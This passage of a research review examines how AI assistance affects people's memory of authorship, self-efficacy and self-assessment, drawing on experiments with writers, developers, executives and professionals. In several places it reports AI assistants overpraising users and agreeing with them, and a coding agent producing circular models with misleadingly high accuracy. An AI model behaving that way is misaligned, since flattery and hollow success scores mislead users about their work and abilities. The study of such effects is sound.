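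People may also own one part of a text and not another. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025), interviews with 18 writers showed separate kinds of ownership based on style, concepts and effort. The lawyer might rightly claim the wording of a recommendation but forget that the idea came from the assistant.

### What people remember a week later

Professionals may have to account for an AI's contribution long after they finish the work, for instance if a court asks which parts of a filing the AI generated. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people remember what an AI contributed to their work. They recruited 184 adults in the US and UK, about three-quarters of whom used AI at least several times a week.

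Each person worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. They first entered five ideas for each problem, each in one to three keywords, and later wrote a sentence elaborating on each idea. They had a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, which produced four combinations. When they had the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could change it only by deleting words; otherwise they had to type everything themselves.

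About a week later, people saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. The screen did not show the original ideas. For each sentence they remembered working on, people said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the study would test their memory, so few are likely to have kept notes.

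| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Confidence about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% | 86.3 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% | 83.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% | 83.4 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% | 83.4 |

The accuracy figures are estimates from a statistical model. Overall, people gave the right source for 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences.

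People seem to have judged where an idea came from partly by who had written the sentence. When they had put an AI idea into their own words, they claimed the idea 62% of the time. When the AI had put their idea into words, they credited the AI with it 36% of the time. A lawyer may therefore later claim too much credit for AI suggestions she rewrote and too little for her own notes that the AI wrote up. The experiment probably encouraged this inference, since people saw only the sentences.

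Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. For AI ideas in their own words, their confidence averaged 80, but they were right 38% of the time. If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, they were overconfident by 42 points. Their confidence was only 0.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 10.6 points when they had done everything themselves. A lawyer in this position would feel no particular doubt to prompt her to check her chat logs.

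At the end, people estimated what percentage of the sources they had identified correctly. They slightly overestimated, with estimates averaging 1.12 times their actual scores for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences. For ideas, someone who got 60% right would think they had got about 67%. People who remembered the sources better were barely aware of it, since the correlation between estimated and actual scores was only 0.13 for ideas, which could be due to chance, and 0.25 for sentences.

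Remembering could be easier or harder in professional work than in this task. A lawyer who spends days on a report has more to remember it by than someone who pasted in three keywords, and she can usually look up old chats. But she may mix her own words with the assistant's within a sentence, which the experiment prevented. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with a human partner. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people unknowingly claimed each other's ideas after brainstorming together, so some of these errors may come from collaboration in general.

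### Separating memory from guessing

Accuracy alone does not reveal how much people remember, because they guess when they have forgotten. Someone who remembers nothing and always answers "mine" will be right about all of her own ideas and wrong about all of the AI's. Zindulka and colleagues therefore used a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps:

1. A person recognises a sentence she worked on with probability d.
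2. If she recognises it, she remembers the source with probability s.
3. If she has forgotten the source, she guesses "AI" with probability β and "mine" with probability 1 − β.

If she has never seen the sentence, she wrongly claims to recognise it with probability f, then guesses the source as in step 3. For items that she did work on and recognises, her chances of naming the right source are:

for the AI's contributions: s + (1 − s)β

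for her own: s + (1 − s)(1 − β)

Better memory raises both of these, whereas a habit of guessing "mine" raises the second and lowers the first. This difference allows the model to estimate memory and guessing separately. The unseen sentences help too, since nobody can remember the source of something they did not work on. The estimates were:

| | Recognised the item (d) | Remembered the source (s) | Guessed "AI" when unsure (β) | Falsely recognised unseen items (f) |
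|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Sentences | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

When people had forgotten the source of an idea or sentence, they credited themselves with 57% of the ideas and the AI with 60% of the sentences. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that ideas resemble people's own thoughts, especially after people have developed them, while fluent sentences sound like a chatbot.

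Overall, people showed only a small bias towards crediting themselves. Under the model, a participant who produced half of the items claims s/2 + (1 − s)(1 − β) of those she recognises, which is 54% of the ideas and 46% of the sentences. Averaging the accuracy figures in the earlier table gives 60% and 50%. People therefore claimed somewhat too many ideas and no more than their share of the sentences. Many of the larger errors cancelled out because people also credited the AI with some of their own ideas.

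The model uses the same values of s and β for all four combinations, and it did not fully reproduce how the answers varied together. It also can't explain the worst result, in which people correctly identified the source of only 37.7% of the AI's ideas that they had put into their own words. With β at 0.43, even someone who remembered nothing would get 43% right. Rewording the ideas seems to have misled people about the ideas' source.

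The excess credit is for ideas, so it may matter more to some professionals than to others. Carrera and colleagues cite research in which academic writers cared most about owning their ideas, while creative writers cared most about owning their language. A lawyer who takes more pride in her judgment than in her prose would be taking too much credit for the part of her work she values most.

### Self-efficacy during and after AI use

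People tend to become less sure of what they can do alone as they work with AI, whereas crediting themselves with the AI's contribution should make them surer. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own. This rating fell by an average of 0.115 points per turn, while trust in the AI rose by 0.111.

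Self-efficacy fell by at least two points from start to finish for 27.5% of people and rose by at least two points for only 4%. The others finished within a point of where they had started, including 10.9% who had dropped by at least two points and then recovered. People whose self-efficacy fell had more of the AI's wording and ideas in their essays than people whose self-efficacy was stable. They also felt less like the author, so their sense of ownership roughly matched their real share of the work.

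Park and colleagues suggest that people compared themselves with an AI that produced polished text almost instantly. But nobody wrote without AI, so some of the fall may have come from finding the essay hard. The three largest groups also started at about 6 out of 7, which left little room to rise. The opening question was about academic writing in general, while later ones were about this essay.

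Writers whose self-efficacy recovered made more requests for feedback than those whose self-efficacy stayed down, who relied heavily on direct edits. Park and colleagues think that asking for feedback keeps writers in charge of their revisions. Praise could also explain the recovery. Their example of a feedback request ends with "What do you think?", which drew more excessive praise from AI models in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests. Park and colleagues did not measure how affirming the replies were, so we can't tell whether the writers' renewed confidence was justified or came from flattery.

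Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak compared ways of using AI in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. The details here come from a Penn State news release, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did a writing task like those in their jobs. Some wrote without AI, some used it to work on their own ideas, and some copied and pasted its answers. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

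After the first task, compared with writing by hand, copying had lowered ownership by nearly 20% and had lowered self-efficacy and the perceived meaning of the work by nearly 10%. People who had used AI to work on their own ideas scored about the same as those who had written by hand. The declines in self-efficacy and meaning persisted after the second task, which everyone did alone.

Copying had also raised enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%. But when the people who had copied had to write for themselves, their satisfaction fell to 21% below that of people who had written without AI both times. They may have been comparing their own text with the AI's. Satisfaction did not fall as much among people who had worked with the AI on their own ideas.

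Penn State's release says the lasting declines suggest that returning to unaided work cannot easily undo the damage. This goes beyond the evidence, because the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes and an effect that persisted through one more task may not last until the next day. The release also does not report how well people wrote alone, so we can't tell whether their lower self-efficacy was more or less accurate.

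### From misplaced credit to self-assessment

Misplaced credit could inflate the lawyer's view of her ability if she forgets which recommendations came from the assistant, counts them as hers, and then judges her expertise by the finished report. The memory experiment supports the first two steps, mainly for ideas people had put into their own words. It did not measure how good people thought they were at solving such problems. The self-efficacy results suggest the opposite effect, as do surveys that link reliance on AI with lower confidence.

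Timing might reconcile them. The people in the self-efficacy experiments had just watched an AI write for them, so its contribution was fresh in their minds. The programming students also divided the credit right after the work, and they seem to have done so fairly. A week later, the source of an idea is harder to recall, but the report is still in the lawyer's files with her name on it. Her confidence might therefore dip at first and rise later. It might also never rise, because she can forget which recommendations the assistant supplied but still remember needing its help.

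No study found so far has followed the same people over time and measured both the credit they claim for earlier AI-assisted work and how they rate their unaided ability.

The memory results suggest a limit on the size of such an effect. In the learning rule, the lawyer credited herself with all 15 points the assistant added to her work, and her overestimation settled at 16.7 points. Zindulka and colleagues' participants claimed only about 40% of the AI's ideas. If the lawyer claims the same share, 6 of the 15 points, her overestimation settles at about 10.7, compared with 6.7 if she claims none. This calculation treats every idea as equally valuable and ignores any of her own ideas that she credits to the AI, so the true figure could be lower.

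Affirmation could change that share. If the assistant suggests a recommendation and later calls it "your insight", the lawyer has an extra reason to remember it as hers. None of these experiments varied how the AI described each party's contribution.

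## Evidence from working professionals

Professionals doing their own jobs should judge their performance better than volunteers solving puzzles, because they know the work well and often find out eventually whether it was good enough. But few studies have compared professionals' opinions of their AI-assisted work with an outside measure. The most careful comparison comes from software development, where researchers can time the tasks.

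### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the randomised trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real bug fixes and features for large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

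METR reports the effect of AI as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A positive number therefore means that tasks took longer with AI, and a negative number means that they took less time.

| | Change in time with AI (S) | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
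| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers' general impression of AI was wrong by 39 percentage points, measured against times they had logged themselves for each task. They usually recorded their screens as well.

They had little chance to notice this, because nobody did the same task twice. A developer who thinks AI saved her 20 minutes has to guess how long she would have taken alone. She may have underestimated the time she spent with AI, or she may have overestimated the time she would have needed without it and so underrated her unaided ability. We can't tell from the developers' single overall estimate which mistake they made, so we shouldn't assume they were overconfident in themselves.

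The developers could otherwise tell long tasks from short ones. Before each coin flip, they predicted how long the task would take with AI and without it. These predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks done with AI, and 0.59 for tasks done without it. But the developers were wrong about how AI would change those times. The outside experts were even further off, although they were not predicting their own performance. Much of the error therefore probably came from a general belief about AI rather than from vanity.

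The developers barely corrected this belief with experience. After each had worked for about 30 hours, with AI allowed on just over half of the tasks, their estimate had moved only 4 points closer to the truth. Even that change may be due to how the questions were asked, since the forecast was an average over many tasks and the later estimate was a single answer.

One possible reason is that the work felt easier. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing on screen. Some said working with AI took less effort. If people judge time partly by effort, an easy two hours could feel shorter than a hard hour and a half. This is a guess, since the trial did not test it.

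Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows developers in general. The developers in their trial knew their code extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and later tools are much more capable. The trial is now mainly useful as evidence that experienced professionals can misjudge what a tool does for them, even after many hours of using it.

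### The later estimates and the minus sign

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% (range −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and −4% (range −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both ranges include zero.

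METR calls the first figure "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, appears to have made this mistake, since it describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged" when it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less.

METR considers its new data unreliable, mainly because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks rather than risk having to work without AI. The missing tasks are probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely to be larger. Tasks had also become harder to time because some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and it is unclear how much of that time belongs to each task.

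These results show how a self-assessment can become accurate by accident. A developer who has believed since early 2025 that AI cuts her working time by 20% may now be about right, even though she is no better at judging it. But many developers have probably raised their estimates as the tools improved. METR mentions that some developers in the new study reported very high speedups, but gives no average to compare with the measured times.

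### Speed is not the same as value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

Both answers can be true of the same person. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build without AI. The rest of the work goes at the usual speed:

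0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

This person can correctly claim to do things 3.9 times as fast. But without AI they probably would not have built the website, because it was not worth the time, so the value of their week may have risen only slightly. Someone who treats 3.9 as a measure of their improvement at the job will be badly wrong.

The same problem affects estimates that do not depend on memory. METR (2026) also analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that the work they did with the agent would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because saving time on selected tasks is different from producing more value.

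METR checked only a few survey respondents' answers against their work. It looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR chose these cases because they were extreme, so they are weak evidence about the typical respondent.

The answers show other signs of imprecision. Someone who would produce half as much value without AI should also say that the same work would have taken twice as long, but METR found that people's answers to two such questions were meaningfully inconsistent. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer.

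METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, learning about a specific bias may help people allow for it. That would be more encouraging than Fernandes and colleagues' finding that people with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. But METR also suggests that its staff may have overcorrected, or that their work offers fewer chances to benefit from AI. Nobody measured their actual gains, so their low estimates are not necessarily the most accurate in the survey.

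Even an accurate estimate of one's own output can leave out the extra work it creates for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites May 2026 data on 22,000 developers, collected by the software-analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers' output was still growing, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. A developer on one of these teams might be right that she finishes more work but still overrate her contribution, because a colleague has to spend more time checking it.

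### Executives forecasting a share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the participants saw a recent price chart for the chip-maker Nvidia, and each privately forecast the share price one month ahead. Half then asked ChatGPT questions, while the other half discussed the stock with their peers.

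The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured the executives, while peers supplied some useful scepticism.

The researchers compared the forecasts with an objective measure, the actual share price. But nearly 300 people forecast the same price, so there was only one outcome to check them against. In an invented example, the price starts at 100, and the average forecast is 110 in the ChatGPT group and 104 in the peer group. The more cautious peer group's average would be closer if the price ended the month below 107, and the ChatGPT group's would be closer if it ended above 107, regardless of which group reasoned better.

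Adding more executives would not solve this problem, because they would all be right or wrong together. The researchers would need forecasts for many companies over many months, including some when optimistic forecasts were right. Nvidia was also an unusual choice because its share price had risen dramatically with the demand for AI. ChatGPT may have been optimistic about the company because much of what people had written about it was.

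One outcome is also not enough to test calibration, since even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of conversation moved people's confidence in different directions than that either group ended up overconfident. It had no comparison group that just thought for longer, so some of the difference may come from peers making people more cautious.

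Parra-Moyano and colleagues measured executives' confidence in a forecast. An executive can be more confident in a forecast that ChatGPT helped her make without thinking any better of her own judgment. It is also unclear whether affirmation contributed to the result. ChatGPT may have agreed with executives who already expected the price to rise, or it may have persuaded doubters with new information. Comparing the first forecasts with the chat transcripts could help distinguish these possibilities.

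### Confidence compared with graded work

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, come closer to measuring how well professionals judge a piece of work. They watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company do an exercise the company had used in hiring data scientists. Each person had 30 minutes and a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

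The data did not record which employees had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct a circular one. For example, it might label employees who work long hours as likely to leave, then use working hours to "predict" who will leave. A model built this way can report an accuracy of 90% or more, but that figure does not measure how well it predicts who actually leaves. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this kind of flaw.

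Such a score is unearned approval, although it contains no compliment. It looks like the result of an objective test, and the user needs some expertise to see that it is meaningless. None of the 12 participants with less data-science experience noticed the circularity in their own models, and only two of the eight with more experience did.

Before the session, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data-science work and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who trusted AI more were much more confident in their output afterwards (rank correlation 0.68) and rated their own success higher (0.45). But graders did not find their work significantly more complete or valid. These professionals' confidence seems to have depended more on their attitude to AI than on the quality of their work.

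With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so Ma and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. People who trusted AI more also tended to rate their own data-science expertise higher (a correlation of 0.51), which may explain some of their confidence. Most participants didn't usually do data science in their jobs, and they may be better at spotting bad work in the tasks they usually do. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

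How much participants completed was a poor guide to how well they understood their work. The researchers asked them to explain what they had built, for example which information the model used. Those who understood their work better had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for those who understood it less. Two designers completed everything but could answer none of the questions about how it worked. Some participants recognized the problem. One said that completing the task was not very hard, but completing it well was "a different question entirely".

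Low trust in AI did not necessarily bring accurate self-assessment either. The designer who trusted AI least produced work that was 63% complete, but gave the lowest possible ratings to her confidence in it, her success and her understanding. She may have been right to doubt work she felt unable to check, but she may also have underrated it because she disliked depending on the agent.

### Surveys that rely on self-reports

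Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. Akgun and Toker (2026) summarise the results in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* The workers rated their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves, or in their ability to evaluate the output, reported more.

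The survey's link between self-confidence and critical thinking does not show that raising a lawyer's confidence through praise would make her more careful. A lawyer who knows contract law well has good reason to be confident and can also see what is wrong with a draft contract, so her knowledge could explain why she reports both confidence and critical thinking. Praise would raise her confidence without adding to her knowledge, and might persuade her that she didn't need to check.

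Nobody tested the workers' ability or observed how critically they thought. People who like to think well of themselves may report both high confidence and careful thinking. Checking less can also be reasonable, since an employee may have good reason to trust AI with a routine summary. Akgun and Toker's own survey of 891 students in the United States and Türkiye also suggests a less direct relationship between confidence and critical thinking. Students' confidence in working with AI did not itself predict whether they reported critical thinking. Their confidence was related to their practical experience with AI, which was linked to reported critical thinking only through how they divided the work and whether they reworked the AI's answers.

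In September 2026, the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* retracted a much-publicised paper that had linked heavy reliance on AI to lower confidence in one's own reasoning. Sarah Baldeo, who runs an AI consulting firm, had published it in April with data from 1,923 adults doing work-like tasks with AI. According to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026), the retraction came after Baldeo refused to share the data with the editors.

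In June, Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reported that researchers at the University of Bern had found results that appeared mathematically impossible and a bar chart whose bars did not match their labels. The researchers also doubted that an online study could have recruited about 600 senior leaders and executives. Baldeo attributed the mismatch in the chart to a rendering error and gave the journal proof of ethics approval. The paper should nevertheless carry no weight as evidence, even though people still cite the press coverage. Its retraction leaves the idea that reliance on AI lowers confidence unproven, but does not show that the idea is false.

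Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 2,500 respondents by the software company GoTo and the research agency Workplace Intelligence. Half of the workers said they relied on AI too much, as did 62% of those in Generation Z. These figures describe how people feel about their reliance, and the survey did not test whether they had lost any skill. A worker might call herself over-reliant because she can no longer write a report alone, or because she feels guilty about using AI for reports she could easily write.

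People may not describe their use of AI accurately. Ma and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the task. Surveys that ask professionals how much they rely on AI cannot detect this kind of error.

### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence in AI-assisted work involves at least three beliefs: how good the output is, how skilled one is at working with AI, and what one could do without it. Treating these as one belief makes the evidence look contradictory. Executives became more confident in a forecast after using ChatGPT, while half of the workers in GoTo's survey worried about their habit of depending on AI too much.

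These beliefs can change in different directions in the same person. After a year with an AI assistant, a lawyer may trust her briefs more because the assistant catches her errors. She may feel more skilled at using it because she has learned which instructions work. She may also doubt that she could still write a good brief alone, because she hasn't tried for months. All three beliefs could be accurate. Her confidence would appear to rise if a survey used the question "How confident are you in your work?" and to fall if it used "Could you do your job without AI?"

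| Study | What people judged | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | How much time AI saved | Logged times on randomly assigned tasks |
| METR's 2026 survey | Speed and value of work with AI | Nothing, apart from public work by two people with extreme answers |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | A forecast made after using ChatGPT or talking to peers | One share price, one month later |
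| Ma and colleagues | Quality of work done with AI | Graders' scores |
| Lee and colleagues' survey | Their own ability, the AI's ability and their ability to evaluate its output | Nothing |
| GoTo's survey | Whether they relied on AI too much | Nothing |

Most of the objective checks measure performance with AI. METR's first trial comes closest to testing beliefs about unaided ability, because developers predicted how long each task would take them without AI and then did nearly half of the tasks without it. The correlation of 0.59 shows that they could rank the tasks by duration fairly well, but not whether they generally expected to be faster or slower than they were. Speed is also only one part of a developer's ability.

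None of these studies set out to measure how much the AI praised or agreed with people. Affirmation might partly explain the developers' optimism about AI, the executives' confidence and the trusting professionals' satisfaction with their work, but each has other plausible explanations. Ma and colleagues saved every exchange between their participants and the coding agent, so researchers could score the praise in them, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did with simulated users. They could then test whether people who received more unearned praise were more confident in work of the same quality.

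## Long-term flattery of executives by colleagues

Long-term flattery of executives by colleagues is the closest human precedent for sustained affirmation by an AI assistant. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) measured how much flattery American chief executives received by asking colleagues how often they had exaggerated their compliments to the executive. It then tracked the executives' companies and careers until 2007.

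### Measuring flattery and self-regard

In January 2001, Park and colleagues surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen public companies with sales above $100 million, leaving out anyone who had held the job for less than a year. Of these, 572 replied, and the main analysis covers 451. They also surveyed 7,683 people who had opportunities to flatter the executives: outside directors at companies where the executive sat on the board, and senior managers who had been in contact with the executive in the past year. About 41% replied. Few were the executive's own subordinates, so most of the flattery came from peers.

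The colleagues answered six questions about the previous 12 months. Four were about compliments, such as how often they had slightly exaggerated the executive's insight on a strategic issue, and two were about agreeing with opinions they did not fully share. On average, each colleague had exaggerated the executive's insight 3.64 times and overstated their agreement on strategy 3.31 times. With about 13 such colleagues, an executive might have received nearly one of each per week.

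The executives' counts of compliments closely matched their colleagues' (average kappa of 0.84), which is surprisingly high agreement for people recalling a whole year of conversations. The match is also odd because the executives counted all compliments on their strategic insight, while the colleagues counted only exaggerated ones. If both counts are right, nearly every compliment was exaggerated.

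To measure self-regard, the researchers asked executives to compare their strategic judgment and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Colleagues rated the executive on the same scale. The researchers counted an executive's self-view as inflated if it exceeded the colleagues' average rating. This measures overplacement, but it uses colleagues' private opinions, which could be wrong, in place of the executive's true rank.

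### From flattery to dismissal

The coefficients below are the paper's t statistics multiplied by their standard errors. Strategic change here means how much a company altered its diversification, debt and spending on things like advertising and research.

| Step | When | Coefficient | Simple correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flattery, more inflated self-view | Flattery during 2000, self-view in January 2001 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
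| More inflated self-view, less strategic change | The next two years | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| Additional effect of an inflated self-view when the company is doing badly | The same two years | −0.64 | – |
| More strategic change, better company performance | Two years after that | 0.28 | – |

Executives who received more flattery had a more inflated view of their own judgment. Those with a more inflated view changed their strategy less, especially when their company was doing worse than its competitors, and companies that changed less went on to perform worse. Poor performance made dismissal more likely. At struggling companies, one standard deviation more flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64%, so a 10% chance of losing the job would rise to about 16%.

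The coefficients depend on how the model scales each measure, so the simple correlations are easier to interpret. A correlation of 0.24 means flattery accounts for about 6% of the variation in how inflated the executives' self-views were.

An inflated self-view may also explain only part of why flattered executives kept their strategies. If flattery worked only through self-view, its simple correlation with strategic change would be about −0.06 (0.24 × −0.26), but it was −0.29. This comparison ignores the stronger effect at struggling companies, but the main model can't show whether flattery also worked in other ways, because it has no direct path from flattery to strategic change. Executives who keep hearing that a strategy is right may become surer of it without becoming surer of their own talent.

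The study also can't show whether compliments and agreement have separate effects, or whether each strengthens the other. Colleagues who did one tended to do the other, and the researchers combined all six questions into a single scale.

### Whether flattery was the cause

Executives with high social status, such as those with elite degrees and several board seats, attracted more flattery. High status could also make them think highly of themselves without any flattery. The main model adjusts flattery and strategic change for many other influences, but flattery is the only influence on self-view that it includes. A rough adjustment for status, favourable press coverage and the company's earlier performance, based on the paper's table of correlations, lowers the correlation between flattery and self-view from 0.24 to about 0.16. A correlation of that size is still unlikely to be due to chance.

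Confident executives may also invite flattery. To check for this, Park and colleagues controlled for narcissism, the executive's need for deference, and how often the executive sought out people of lower status. Their most useful check used self-ratings from two consecutive years for 313 executives, and they report that the results held after controlling for the earlier rating. Colleagues also privately thought no less of flattered executives than of others, so they were not simply consoling the weak ones.

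These checks make it more plausible that flattery inflated executives' self-views, but the study did not assign flattery at random. Executives and colleagues reported the past year's flattery in the same round of surveys that measured self-view, so there is little real time lag in the first step, from flattery to self-view. An unrecorded success, such as a well-handled crisis, could have both drawn compliments and raised an executive's confidence.

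The correlations are also weak evidence that the effects of flattery accumulate or persist. Executives who reported receiving more flattery a year earlier tended to have a slightly more inflated self-view, even after allowing for the latest year's flattery (a partial correlation of about 0.10). But executives who think highly of themselves may just remember more compliments.

### Good news and bad news about one's own ability

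Flattered executives heard roughly as much bad news about their company as other executives did, but they may have given it too little weight. Economists have studied whether people also give too little weight to bad news about their own ability. They usually give participants a test, tell them something true but incomplete about their rank, and compare their new beliefs with those that Bayes' rule would produce.

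Studies disagree on whether people give more weight to good news than to bad. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), people gave much more weight to good news about their ability, and changed their beliefs too little overall. Both biases were much weaker when the news wasn't about them. But in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, Coutts (2017) found that people gave more weight to bad news, even on neutral subjects, and warns against treating such asymmetries as self-flattery. *Belief updating* found no asymmetry in purely financial judgments, which would fit a bias that appears only when self-image is at stake. In *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, Kozakiewicz (2024) notes that earlier studies disagree even on the direction of the bias, and reports a strong tilt towards good news in a new experiment.

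Some of the disagreement may come from how much people care about the result and how soon they will learn the truth. In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2022) made a task seem more important to participants' self-image, and the participants' beliefs became more optimistic. Those who got more bad news tended to play down the task's importance. *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, a project page from the university FernUni, describes an experiment in which people leaned towards good news when they did not expect to learn their true rank soon, but not when they were about to learn it. A lawyer who expects always to work with her AI assistant may never expect to find out how able she is without it, which leaves her plenty of room to be optimistic about that ability.

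Positive feedback may also affect beliefs for longer than negative feedback. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that the effect of positive feedback lasted while that of negative feedback faded, partly because people recalled negative feedback less well. Rewarding people for accurate beliefs reduced this bias. However, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar, in *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, measured beliefs a week after feedback and found that wishful thinking did not explain their results well.

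The best workplace evidence comes from *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022), which studied about 230 store managers whose company ranked them every quarter and paid bonuses by rank. When the managers predicted their next ranking, 48% were more optimistic than their past results justified and 21% were more pessimistic. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the rest. When asked to recall a ranking they had received two months earlier, top performers were accurate, while the others tended to remember a better one. Those who did were also more likely to be overconfident in their predictions.

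Biased memory may have kept the managers overconfident, but overconfidence could also have biased their memories, since a manager who has forgotten her ranking will probably guess from her general opinion of herself. Either way, the managers stayed overconfident despite frequent, objective feedback, so real outcomes may correct a self-estimate less than they do in the learning rule. If the lawyer in that example gives real outcomes half as much weight as praise, her overestimation settles at 10 points instead of 6.7.

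### How flattery by AI differs

An AI assistant can affirm people far more often than colleagues do. Suppose an assistant gives a lawyer ten replies about her work each working day and overpraises her in 12 to 32% of them, as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests. It would overpraise her roughly 300 to 800 times a year, compared with about 50 exaggerated compliments on strategic insight for each executive. The higher frequency should strengthen the effect, but probably not in proportion. Park and colleagues cite research in which people questioned a message less when they had already heard it from someone else. Praise from a dozen people looks like a consensus to an executive, whereas all of the lawyer's praise comes from one assistant.

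Executives have good reason to suspect flattery, since they can help a colleague get a board seat. Yet people are much better at spotting flattery of others than flattery of themselves, according to research that Park and colleagues cite. An AI assistant has no career to advance, so its users may be even less suspicious. Boyer's *Warning to CEOs* quotes Ithai Stern, one of the researchers, advising executives to consult smart, candid people who don't depend on them for a job. The lawyer might think her assistant fits this description because it doesn't depend on her for a job, but its training may have rewarded agreement. The apparent lack of a motive would strengthen the effect of flattery on users who see AI as neutral, but would matter less for those who know how readily assistants give praise.

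Professionals probably give more weight to praise from colleagues than from AI because they consider colleagues better qualified to judge them. Favourable press coverage seemed to make executives less likely to change strategy, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that executives respect other business leaders' opinions more than journalists'. A lawyer may likewise trust her AI assistant on case law but doubt that it can judge her as a lawyer, since it has never seen her in court. She can also learn about her standing in the firm from a respected partner's praise, but not from an assistant's. Both differences should make AI praise less influential than praise from colleagues, although the difference in perceived expertise may shrink as people come to regard assistants as experts.

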